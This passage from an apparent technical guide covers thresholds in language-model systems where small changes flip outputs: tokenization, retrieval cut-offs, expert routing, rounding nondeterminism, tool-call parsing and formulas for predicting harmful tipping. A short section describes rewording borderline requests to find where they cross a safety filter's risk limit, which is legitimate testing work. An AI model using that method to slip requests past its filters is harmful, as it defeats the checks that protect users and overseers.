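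In one example from Tang and colleagues, a model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome" but a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome". They then gave models the same characters split into different tokens. Searching for the best split repaired an average of 85% of glitch tokens, which suggests that the tokens themselves, rather than the rarity of the words, caused most of the failures. When they instead deleted the merge rules that create glitch tokens, the overall failure rate rose. The token "Infrastructure", for example, could no longer form because it depends on the glitch token "rastructure".

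### Cutting off context and selecting passages

Every language model has a maximum input length, and many applications set a lower limit. When the text exceeds the limit, the application has to drop something, often the oldest messages or the lowest-ranked documents. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens, fixed instructions take up 500 and five documents take up 1,480 each, which leaves 100 tokens for the question. If the application drops whole documents, a question of 101 tokens makes it remove 1,480 tokens of evidence.

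A tester can pad the question with harmless words until the total length is just below the limit, then just above it, and log the exact prompt that reaches the model each time. The drop should appear at the limit, whereas the more general loss of accuracy in long contexts occurs well below it.

Systems that look up documents typically convert the question and each stored passage into vectors, score their similarity and keep the top k passages. With k = 5, the threshold lies between the fifth and sixth scores. If these are 0.712 and 0.709, a rewording that lowers the first and raises the second by 0.002 each swaps the two passages. A tester can log both scores for each question and its rewordings, without running the language model, to find the questions with the smallest gaps. The tester can then give the model each of the two passages in turn, with the question unchanged, to see whether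 the swap affects the answer.

Dividing documents into passages can create another threshold. If the system cuts them every 300 words, adding one sentence near the beginning of a document shifts every later cut. A fact and its qualification may then end up in separate passages, and the system may retrieve only one of them.

### Routing tokens to experts

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain a set of smaller networks, the experts, and a router that scores them for each token and uses only the k with the highest scores. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, write the layer's output for an input x as

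f(x) = Σ G_i(x) E_i(x), with G_i(x) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i, z_i is its score, and both sums cover only the selected experts. With k = 2 and scores of 2.00, 1.00 and 0.99, the top two experts receive weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the third score rises just above the second, the third expert replaces the second and receives the 0.27 weight. The output then jumps by 0.27 times the difference between those two experts' outputs, however small the input change was.

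The jumps lie exactly where the k-th and (k+1)-th highest expert scores tie. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that near-ties at this cut-off among three or more experts take up a vanishing share of the input space compared with near-ties between two, so checking the gap between those two scores is usually enough. They also propose a repair that gradually blends in experts whose scores are close to the cut-off.

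Running the same model on different software can change which experts it selects. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two engines, the programs that carry out a model's calculations, on one model with 24 expert layers. The engines selected different experts in an average of 3.69 layers per token position, and they agreed in every layer at only 8.0% of positions. The final scores also differed more where the engines disagreed in more layers. The standard deviation of the score differences was 0.240 where they agreed in every layer and 0.457 where they disagreed in at least seven. This correlation doesn't establish that the switches caused the larger differences, and the scores differed even where no experts switched.

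Routing looks steadier in other measurements. In *L2R* (2026), a standard router kept its top expert in 97.4% of cases under small random noise, while a compressed design kept it in only 67.3%. But even rare changes add up over many layers. If each of 24 layers independently kept its top expert 97.4% of the time, only about 53% of tokens would keep their top expert in every layer.

*Variational Routing* (2026) reports that Granite-MoE-3B lost stability sharply under noise with a standard deviation of only 0.5% of the average length of a token's vector. If that figure applies to each coordinate separately, the total noise is much larger, at about 19% of the vector's length for a vector with 1,500 coordinates. Testers who add noise should therefore report its total length relative to the input's length.

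### How rounding makes a staircase

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a function that is smooth on paper becomes a series of flat steps and jumps when a computer evaluates it. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can represent numbers between 1 and 2 only at intervals of about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of addition changes the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half an interval, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

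Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, measured the resulting staircase in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They shifted the vectors that represent a prompt in tiny steps and divided the change in the model's final internal vector by the length of each step. The median ratio was 0.0 for both models, while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. Most steps left the final vector unchanged, and a few caused jumps that were small in absolute terms but enormous relative to the step.

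On these prompts, the jumps would rarely have changed the next word, because the internal vector moved by at most 0.015 in total, while the top-scoring token led by 0.5 or more. To see the effect on a decision, Islam and colleagues shifted the vectors for "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens almost tied. They then recorded which token scored highest over a grid of further shifts, up to 10⁻⁸ in either direction along each coordinate, in steps of 10⁻¹⁰. Between 15.4% and 16.3% of neighbouring cells had different top tokens, whereas a single straight boundary would have separated at most about 0.5%. The map broke into roughly 800 separate regions, so at this scale a search for one exact crossing point has no unique answer.

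The 16% figure comes from one prompt that the researchers had deliberately moved to a near-tie, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary prompts flip. They also tested only two models and changed the internal vectors instead of the text. No typed edit produces a shift as small as 10⁻⁸, but rounding differences do, and these can arise even when the text stays the same.

### Choosing the next token at temperature zero

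At temperature 0, the threshold for the next token is a tie between the top two scores. Identical prompts can still give different answers in this setting, contrary to what users often expect, because servers usually process several requests together as a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software divides long sums, which changes the order of addition and hence the rounding. When the top two scores are nearly tied, the rounding can change which token is chosen, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

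Parallel hardware alone does not explain the variation. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 repetitions of the same matrix multiplication on one graphics processor (GPU) gave exactly the same result. According to a summary of the paper on OpenAI's developer forum, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers on standard software, but only one on software that added numbers in the same order for every batch size.

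A larger batch doesn't necessarily cause a larger disturbance. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B, both by itself and in four kinds of batch. The answer changed in a batch of 8, starting at the 58th token, but not in batches of 32 or 128.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of the number format. They compared Qwen2.5-0.5B's choice of next token at 32,640 positions when each text was run alone and when it was run in a batch of 32. As a control, they ran each text alone a second time, and no choice changed.

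| Number format | Smallest non-zero change in the margin | Flips caused by batching |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 0.000001 | 0 |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 0.0078 | 45 (0.14%) |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 0.0625 | 320 (1.0%) |

The smallest change is 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16, and 8,192 times larger in FP16 than in FP32. Both ratios follow from the number of binary digits each format keeps, so a tester can predict them from the format alone. The tokens at risk are those with a small margin between the top two scores. In another FP16 run, all 62 flips occurred where this margin was less than 0.05. Positions with margins that small made up 4.3% of the total, and fewer than one in twenty of them flipped.

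These measurements come from a very small model, but *MarginGate* (2026) uses the same signal on larger ones. It recomputes a token, using a fixed order of addition, only when the margin is small. On Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing 18.56% of tokens was enough to make whole answers reproducible.

A test at one text length can miss changes caused by batching. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed no margins for texts of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed about 54% of the margins, while a batch of 32 changed none. A tester should therefore use the text lengths and batch sizes that the system will handle in use.

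Long reasoning is especially vulnerable because one early flip can send the rest of an answer in a different direction. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, or almost three problems. The standard deviation fell to 5.74 points in FP16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning, it was 1.71 points in BF16. Some small variation remained in FP32 on other tests.

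This variation is part of the noise floor, which a tester has to subtract before attributing a flip to an edit. If the tester controls the server, a deterministic mode such as SGLang's can remove the batch effect.

### Filters, model routers and tool calls

Many applications use smaller classifiers alongside the language model. A filter blocks a request or an answer if its risk score reaches a limit, and a model router sends apparently easy questions to a cheap model and harder ones to a stronger model. Both work like the lender's approval rule, so two wordings of a question can score almost the same but go to different models, which may give quite different answers.

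To test a score threshold, a tester can score a sample of real requests, pick those closest to the threshold on each side, and reword them to see whether they cross it. If the threshold determines which of two models a router uses, sending the same request to both shows whether the choice affects the result. For filters built from decision trees, the model file lists every threshold, and exact methods can calculate the smallest input change that would alter the filter's decision.

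Language models that use outside software, such as a search engine or a payment service, usually request it by writing a tool call in a fixed format. A conventional program, the parser, then reads the call. A missing bracket can turn a valid request into an error, and a comma in "1,000" may make the parser reject the number or read it as 1. Without running the language model, a tester can take a valid call, remove or change one character at a time, and record whether the system rejects the altered call, tries again or carries out something else.

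Text can also turn into a command by accident. When Land and Bartolo prompted Mistral's large model to repeat strings it might mishandle, the model occasionally produced the special token that marks a tool call. A tester should check what the surrounding software does when that token appears in an ordinary answer.

### A threshold inventory

A tester can copy the following list for any language-model system and delete the rows that do not apply.

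| Point of choice | What to record | Small change to try | Test on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input or output filter | Risk score and limit | Reword a borderline request | Compare requests just below and just above the limit |
| Model router | Routing score and limit | Reword a borderline question | Send the same question to both models |
| Retrieval | Scores of passages k and k+1 | Reword the question | Supply each passage in turn |
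| Context limit | Token count and rule for dropping text | Add or remove one word | Pad to just under and just over the limit |
| Tokenizer | Token numbers before and after the edit | Add a space or change a letter | Compare edits that do and do not regroup tokens |
| Glitch tokens | Vector length or distance from unused tokens | Use a flagged token in a prompt | Supply the same text as different tokens |
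| Expert routing | Scores of experts k and k+1 in each layer | Change the engine or add measured noise | Force the other expert |
| Next token | Margin, number format and batch size | Change the batch size | Continue the answer from each of the top two tokens |
| Tool-call parser | Accepted format and response to errors | Remove a bracket or add a comma | Submit a valid call and its altered copy |

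Each row should also list the current setting, the software version, the closest known case on each side of the threshold, and the result of forcing the choice. A new model, tokenizer or engine can move several thresholds at once, so the tester should retest the affected rows after every update. Vendors may not reveal some values, such as router scores inside a hosted model. Those thresholds still belong in the inventory, but the tester has to look for their effects by changing the input and comparing the final outputs.

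## Formulas that predict when a language model's answer will change

A tester who has read a system's design knows where its thresholds are, but usually not which text will cross them. A few researchers have tried to calculate this for language models from the model's internal vectors or output probabilities. Two physicists at George Washington University have made the boldest claims. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2025) objected that no existing science could predict when an answer is likely to turn wrong or dangerous partway through. They then derived a formula for that moment in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026).

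### Deriving the tipping formula from one attention head

An attention head is one of the units that compute a transformer's weighted averages over tokens. Johnson and Huo treat the whole model as a single head and each phrase or sentence as a single token. They use these symbols:

- B is the average vector of acceptable outputs, such as statements that the Earth is round.
- D is the average vector of undesirable outputs, such as statements that it is flat.
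- P_1, P_2 and so on are the vectors of the conversation so far. It may contain neutral questions (A) and other material (C).
- T_eff, the effective temperature, sets how evenly the head spreads its attention. It is separate from the sampling temperature.
- n* is the number of B outputs before the first D.

After n outputs of type B, the head compares the latest B with every item before it. It gives each earlier item P_i a weight proportional to exp(P_i · B / T_eff), and each B a weight proportional to exp(B · B / T_eff). It then adds up the vectors with these weights to form a context vector c. At a low sampling temperature, the next output is D if c · D is larger than c · B, and B otherwise.

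Each item in the conversation therefore adds (P_i · B − P_i · D) × exp(P_i · B / T_eff) to B's lead. Each B already produced takes away (B · D − B · B) × exp(B · B / T_eff). The lead runs out when n reaches

n* = Σ (P_i · B − P_i · D) exp(P_i · B / T_eff) / [(B · D − B · B) exp(B · B / T_eff)]

rounded up to a whole number. If the sum on top is negative, the formula predicts an immediate tip, so n* is 0. If B · D is smaller than B · B, each B output strengthens B's lead instead, and a model that starts with B stays there.

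Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with the two-dimensional vectors B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). With T_eff = 1, the contributions are as follows.

| Item | Dot product with B | Dot product with D | Weight | Contribution to B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.4, −0.3) | 0.32 | 0.21 | 1.377 | 0.1515 |
| C = (0.2, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1.174 | −0.1408 |
| C = (−0.2, −0.2) | −0.16 | −0.28 | 0.852 | 0.1023 |
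| Each B output | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.896 | −0.1517 |

Suppose the conversation so far is ACCA. With C = (0.2, 0.2), B starts with a lead of about 0.021. Dividing this by 0.1517 gives 0.14, so the model tips after one B. With C = (−0.2, −0.2), the lead is about 0.507 and the ratio is 3.3, so the model tips after four Bs. Inserting material that points away from D therefore delays the tip.

The prediction is sensitive to small changes. For the single prompt A, the ratio is 0.998, which rounds up to a prediction of 1. Moving A's second coordinate from −0.30 to −0.31 raises the ratio to 1.04 and the prediction to 2. The prediction also depends on the choice of T_eff. Standard attention divides dot products by the square root of the head's dimension. That dimension is 64 in GPT-2, so T_eff would be 8. The two ACCA conversations would then tip after 0 and 6 outputs instead of 1 and 4.

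A delayed tip also requires B · D to exceed B · B, which is impossible if all the vectors have the same length. In the example, D has a length of 1.03 and B has a length of 0.8. But Huo and Johnson (2026) point out in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* that GPT-2 rescales vectors to a standard length before each block of calculations. Learned weights can make the lengths differ again, so the rescaling does not rule out delayed tips, but it makes the raw lengths a doubtful basis for predicting them.

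The formula can also miss the effect of a conversation's order. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* describes a test in which GPT-2 gave acceptable answers to a series of questions when "Are vaccines bad?" came first, and worrying ones when it came last. The formula adds up the items in the conversation, so ACCA and AACC give the same n* unless the order changes the vectors themselves. In the single-head model, however, the last item sets the attention weights for the first output. When the conversation ends with C = (0.2, 0.2), the first output is D, although the formula gives n* = 1, so a tester should check the first output separately.

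### How well the formula did in tests

In a February 2026 preprint, Johnson and Huo tested six open models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. They used three prompts per model, for 18 cases, excluding a factual control. To locate B and D, they took vectors from each model's second-to-last layer and averaged them over six phrases of each kind. Vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions, so a tester has to run most of the model to use the formula.

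The main test was whether the formula could tell an immediate tip from a delayed one. It was right in 15 of 16 cases, after Johnson and Huo excluded two that lay close to the boundary. Their p-value of 0.0003 compares the formula with random guessing. Most tips in the sample were immediate, so always predicting an immediate tip is a stronger baseline. That rule was right in 13 of all 18 cases, and the formula in 16. Even if the formula was right wherever the rule was, the two differed in only three cases, and all three would favor the formula by chance one time in eight. The cases are also not independent, because the models shared the same prompts and phrases.

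Part of the agreement also comes from the method itself. To make a prediction, Johnson and Huo let the model generate one token, then compare the resulting vector with B and D. They record an "observed" tip at the first token where the vector's dot product with D is at least as large as its dot product with B. For immediate tips, the prediction and the observation therefore use nearly the same calculation. They also treat an error of one in n* as within the expected accuracy, although that can be the difference between an immediate tip and a delayed one.

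To check the vector measure against the models' written output, Johnson and Huo generated 704 sentences, including those for the control prompt, and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, label each as acceptable or not. Labels assigned by hand agreed perfectly with Claude's. The labels and the vector measure agreed in 16 of the 18 cases on whether any undesirable content appeared. Both mismatches involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which the vectors placed near D although the sentence is correct. This error is likely when vectors are averaged over tokens, because "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat" differ by one word. It is a serious gap for testers, since adding "not" is a small edit that should change the answer.

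The formula's most useful prediction to test is that an added sentence will move the tip by a calculable amount. The only evidence for this is the two-dimensional example and some GPT-2 conversations, and Johnson and Huo did not report how often the calculated shift matched a measured one. They also cite *Fake Friend*, a 2025 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its researchers sent 60 risky prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times each and found harmful content in 53% of the responses. But outsiders cannot read that model's vectors, so Johnson and Huo had no calculated prediction to compare with these results.

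### Larger models and outside criticism

The journal *Patterns* published the paper in October 2026 under the same title, with a seventh model added. News reports give two different scores for the formula. Homeland Security News Wire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* reports 18 correct predictions out of 19, while Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports 19 out of 21. Both scores probably come from the same experiment, with the first leaving out two cases near the boundary, as the preprint did. Seven models with three prompts each make 21 cases, and both scores fit the earlier 15 of 16 and 16 of 18 if the formula was right on all three of the new model's prompts.

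Huo and Johnson's paper of July 2026 likewise reports 19 of 21, on seven models that include Pythia-12B, with 12 billion parameters. It also replaces the single head with a stack of layers. In this version, a model tips from B to D when the original prompt's share of its current internal vector falls to a critical value,

B · (D − B) / [(A − B) · (B − D)]

With the vectors above, the critical value is 0.08 / 0.19, or 42.11%. After one B output, the single head gives the prompt a share of 42.07%, just below the critical value, which agrees with the ratio of 0.998. Extra layers delay the tip by mixing more of the prompt into later positions. In Huo and Johnson's calculations, this effect levels off after about five layers.

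The mathematics leaves out much of a real transformer, including its position signals, its learned attention weights and the feed-forward networks between attention steps. Huo and Johnson removed the feed-forward networks and the rescaling from GPT-2 and found that it still fell into repeating itself. Attention alone can therefore cause that kind of tip, but repetition is a different failure from harmful advice. As further support, they cite their own companion paper, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), in which the gap between B and D in Pythia-12B formed as text passed through the layers. This is another reason to doubt that anyone could predict the tip from the input alone.

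Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield who was not involved in the work, told Live Science that the formula is "like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". He objected that the simplified model cannot represent safety training, that the tested models are old and basic, and that the results are not significant evidence for the conclusions. Johnson replied that the tested models have the same mechanical design as the most advanced systems and that some tests used billion-parameter models. But only one of the seven models, Pythia-12B, has more than a billion parameters.

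Johnson and Huo concede that safety training could in principle move B and D far enough apart that a delayed tip never occurs for a given topic. They argue that it cannot remove the competition, so a new topic or a hostile prompt could bring the tip back. They may be right, but the formula's usefulness then depends on measurements in current, safety-trained assistants, which the published tests do not include. According to Nautilus, the formula also works less well when several answers compete than when one good and one bad answer dominate.

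### A bound on the effect of rewording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start from two prompts with the same meaning. At a given layer, the model represents them by hidden states h_0 and h_1. Let π be the probability that the model gives to a particular next token, such as the letter of the correct option. For a small enough step between hidden states, the gradient of log π gives the approximate change:

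log π(h_1) − log π(h_0) ≈ ∇ log π(h_0) · (h_1 − h_0)

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. This gives Liu and Chu's bound:

|change in log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π(h_0)‖ × ‖h_1 − h_0‖

The first line is an approximation, so the second is a true bound only where the approximation is good. Liu and Chu assume that prompts with the same meaning have hidden states that are close together, but their own measurements conflict with this. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between these hidden states grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

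The loan model from the first section shows what can go wrong. For an applicant at x = 0.75, the approval score p is 0.993 and the slope of log p is only 0.13.

| Fall in x | Bound from the slope at x = 0.75 | Actual fall in log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 5.0 |

For the largest step, the actual change is 75 times the bound. The slope is small where the model is confident, so the bound fails worst on confident answers that later flip. Using the largest slope anywhere between the two points would make the bound valid. In the loan model, that slope is just under 20, which gives a loose limit of about 10. For a language model, the valid bound needs a local Lipschitz constant for the whole region between the two hidden states, which the gradient at one prompt does not provide.

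Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors. A tester can measure them by computing both sides of the inequality for many pairs of prompts and counting, for each layer, how often the actual change exceeds the bound. If the curvature stays the same, the error grows with the square of the distance, so it is 4,900 times as large at a distance of 70 as at a distance of 1.

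A large bound does not imply a large change either. In 3,000 dimensions, the dot product for a random step is typically about 1/55 of the bound, because the step is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Liu and Chu still attribute prompt sensitivity to the bound's size. They contrast language models, which they say push equivalent prompts apart, with an image classifier that draws images of the same class together over most of its layers. But they scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. They can't have scaled the language models' vectors this way, because one distance is 70. Some of the apparent separation may therefore come from hidden states getting longer from layer to layer.

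### What the rewording experiments show

Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests and 12 templates for presenting them. They compared the bound with an existing measure, PromptSensiScore. For each question, this measure takes the share of template pairs in which one template leads to a correct answer and the other to a wrong one, then averages those shares over all questions. If 9 of the 12 templates lead to a correct answer, 27 of the 66 pairs differ, so the score for that question is 0.41. The highest possible score with 12 templates is 0.55, although the scale nominally runs to 1.

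Within each model family, models with a larger bound, averaged over layers, also had a higher PromptSensiScore. This correlation is across whole models, with only two or three in each family. It may help someone choose between two sizes of the same model, but it does not show that the bound identifies which questions or rewordings are most likely to make the answer change.

To test for cause, Liu and Chu ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with that of the reworded prompt, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 when they replaced it halfway through, and to 0.73, a factor of about 2, when they replaced it three-quarters of the way through. The result shows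 that the difference between prompts passes through these states. It is weaker evidence for the role of distance, because copying a state transfers everything in it and would make the outputs more similar under almost any explanation.

Some of the measurements could help a tester decide what to try first. Typos usually moved the hidden states farthest, followed by changes to spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing up to three words with equivalents. Liu and Chu attribute the larger effect of typos to their breaking up tokens. This order ranks only how far the hidden states moved, so a tester should check it against how often answers actually change. The comparison of synonyms with rearranged tokens is harder to use because the main text and the appendix give opposite results. In all but the two smallest GPT-2 models, the template explained more of the variation in the next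 token's score than the question did, so there is good reason to test several templates.

A practical drawback of using the bound as a forecast is that computing the distance requires running the model on both the original and the reworded prompt. Once a tester has the hidden state from a late layer, running the remaining layers and measuring the actual change takes little extra work.

### Short stretches in which the outcome is settled

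A different approach tracks the probability of each outcome as the model writes. Suppose each answer to a question is either right or wrong, and let q_t be the probability that the answer will be wrong, given its first t tokens. A critical window is a short stretch of tokens over which q_t moves from an intermediate value to nearly 0 or 1. The idea came from work on diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in steps and often fix a major feature within a few steps. *Blink of an Eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) extended the theory to language models.

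Bayes' rule explains how a window arises. Each new token multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by

(probability of the token in answers that end up wrong) / (its probability in answers that end up right)

where both probabilities take the text so far as given. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, so the odds are 1 to 9. Opening words that are equally common in both groups leave the odds alone. If the next three tokens are each nine times as likely in wrong answers, the odds rise to 1, then 9, then 81, and q_t goes from 10% to 50%, 90% and 98.8%. Three tokens have settled an answer that may run to hundreds.

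The theory locates the window by comparing the two groups' partial texts. An answer can still end up in either group while their openings are much the same, but its group is fixed once the openings hardly overlap. To compute the window in advance, a tester would need to define the groups and know how likely every partial text is within each. That requires the distribution of complete answers to the prompt, and no formula provides it for a real language model. In practice, testers estimate q_t by cutting an answer off after t tokens, letting the model finish it many times, and counting the wrong results.

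Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used repeated sampling of this kind in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They looked for forking tokens, which are single tokens where choosing an alternative leads to very different outcomes, and found many, including some punctuation marks. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it involves generating a lot of text. Sampling 100 continuations from every position in a 300-token answer, with an average length of 150 tokens, produces 4.5 million tokens. Even then, each estimated probability has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

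The probability of a wrong answer, q_t, may not reveal a fork before the model reaches it. Suppose the next token is "so" with probability 0.6 or "but" with probability 0.4, and the answer ends up wrong in 5% of cases after "so" and 90% after "but". Before the choice, q_t is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 90% = 39%. It could also be 39% for an answer whose risk changes slowly over the next hundred tokens. Uncertainty about the next token doesn't reliably identify a fork either, because a model may assign similar probabilities to two synonyms that lead to the same result.

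Forking tokens help explain why the rounding differences described earlier sometimes change a whole answer and sometimes only a word. They also suggest where to look when a prompt edit flips the answer. A tester can find where the two answers first diverge and sample continuations from both versions at that point. If the outcomes already differ strongly there, the fork is at or before the divergence; otherwise, something later in the text determined the answer.

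### Where each result falls on the four levels

Nobody has shown that any of these methods can predict which edit will flip a given answer. The tipping formula comes closest in form, because it calculates the effect of added text, but it has mostly been tested on a less specific question.

| Result | What a tester needs first | Level supported so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping formula (Johnson and Huo) | Hidden states for the prompt and one generated token, plus example phrases for B and D | Weak evidence for level 3: sorting prompts into immediate and delayed tips |
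| First-order bound (Liu and Chu) | The gradient at the original prompt and hidden states for both wordings | Tentative evidence for level 2: comparing the sensitivity of models in one family |
| Theory of critical windows | Defined groups of outcomes and the distribution of complete answers | Level 1: sudden settling can occur when answers fall into distinct groups |
| Forking-token experiments | Many continuations from each position in an answer | None in advance: they find the location within an answer by running the model |

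## Ranking inputs by how likely they are to flip

A tester who can't predict which edit will flip an answer can still rank inputs by risk and test the riskiest first. The ranking has to take much less compute than the tests it replaces. Most ranking signals start from the margin on the original input, which can be computed with a single run of the model.

### The first-order distance to the boundary

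The margin m(x) alone does not show how quickly an input change can remove the top answer's lead. For a small change δ, the gradient of the margin, ∇m, gives the approximation

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x) · δ

A step of a given length lowers the margin most when it points directly against the gradient. The margin then falls by the length of the step times the length of the gradient, and it reaches zero at a distance of about

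r = m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖

Suppose the margin is 2 and its gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The estimated distance is 2/5 = 0.4. The corresponding step is (−0.24, −0.32), which lowers the margin by 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. If the perturbation set limits how much each coordinate can change instead of the total length of the step, the divisor is 3 + 4 = 7 and the distance is 0.29.

Dividing each input's margin by the length of its gradient can reverse a ranking based on margin alone. An input with a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of length 0.5 has an estimated distance of 1 to the decision boundary, while one with a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 10 has an estimated distance of 0.2. With more than two classes, the tester should repeat the calculation for every class other than the predicted one, because the class with the second-highest score doesn't always have the nearest boundary.

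The formula treats the margin as changing linearly with the input. The table compares the formula's estimates with the true distances for four approved applicants in the loan model. One set of estimates uses the margin in probabilities, and the other uses the raw score, 20(x − 0.5), from which the model computes the probability.

| Applicant | True distance | Estimate from probabilities | Estimate from raw scores |
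|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 75 | 0.40 |

As with Liu and Chu's bound on rewording, the gradient of a probability is small where the model is confident, so the estimate becomes very large. Raw scores avoid this problem, so they are the better choice where the system provides them.

In a deep network, raw scores can curve too, so the estimated distance to a flip can be too large or too small. If the margin along some direction is 1 − t − 10t², the estimated distance is 1 but the true distance is 0.27. If the margin is 1 − t + 0.3t², the estimate is again 1, but the margin never falls below about 0.17, so there is no flip in that direction. With text, replacing even one token can be too large a step for a straight-line estimate.

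### CLEVER and hidden gradients

Weng and colleagues proposed the CLEVER score in 2018. It replaces the slope at one point with an estimate of L, the steepest slope within a radius R. As for the loan applicant at 0.6 in the first section, dividing the margin by L gives a distance within which no flip can occur, although here only up to R. Computing L exactly is rarely practical for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it from a sample:

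1. Draw several hundred batches of random points within distance R of the input.
2. Compute the length of the margin's gradient at each point, and keep the largest value from each batch.
3. Fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima, and use that limit as L.
4. Divide the margin by L and cap the result at R. Repeat for each rival class and keep the smallest result.

For the applicant at 0.75, the steepest slope of the probability margin within a radius of 0.3 is 10, so the score is about 0.10. This underestimates the true distance of 0.25, which is a safer mistake than the overestimate of 3.7 in the table.

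The method needs a lot of computation, since 500 batches of 1,000 points take half a million gradient calculations. It can also miss a narrow steep region. If the region fills a millionth of the neighbourhood, there is about a 61% chance that none of half a million random points will land in it.

Goodfellow objected in 2018 that CLEVER only estimates a lower bound, so the true distance may be smaller than the score, and that hidden gradients make the score too high. Suppose the lender rounds x to one decimal place before scoring it. An applicant at 0.56 counts as 0.6 and would lose approval just below 0.45, a distance of 0.11. But the gradient is zero at practically every sampled point, so CLEVER returns its cap, R, however large the tester made it. Weng and colleagues later suggested replacing such a step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradients. The tester then has to know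 that the rounding step exists, which is another reason to keep a threshold inventory. CLEVER can help to rank inputs, but a high score does not guarantee that an input is far from flipping.

### Evidence for margin and entropy

The margin alone, with no gradient, can be a strong signal. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on French multiple-choice questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or keyboard typos. Each of the 3,360 test questions had a lightly edited version and a more heavily edited one. For each model, Yu and colleagues took the questions it had answered correctly before the edits, sorted them by the gap between the top two answer probabilities, and divided them into four equal groups.

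The lowest-margin group contained 63% to 97% of the flips from right to wrong, depending on the model and the strength of the edits. Each group would contain about 25% if the margin did not help predict these flips. The table shows two of the models under the heavier edits, with flip rates calculated from the reported counts and accuracies.

| Model | Flips from right to wrong | Share in the lowest-margin quarter | Flip rate in that quarter | Flip rate in the rest |
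|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79 | 94% | 10.9% | 0.25% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 178 | 63% | 21.6% | 4.1% |

For Qwen3-32B, testing only the quarter of questions with the lowest margins would have found 94% of the flips. About nine in ten questions in that quarter still kept their correct answers, so an input with a low margin is at higher risk but usually won't flip. The grouping also left out questions that the model had answered wrongly before any change. A tester without an answer key can't exclude them, and would use some of the tests on answers that were already wrong.

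Entropy is a related signal that measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0.69 when the model gives each answer 50%, 0.33 when it gives one answer 90%, and 0.06 at 99%. Entropy and margin always rank inputs in the same order when there are only two answers, but can rank them differently when there are three or more. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 have a lower entropy (0.74) than 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 (1.09), even though the top two answers are much closer to a tie in the first set. The margin is therefore the more direct signal of a likely flip.

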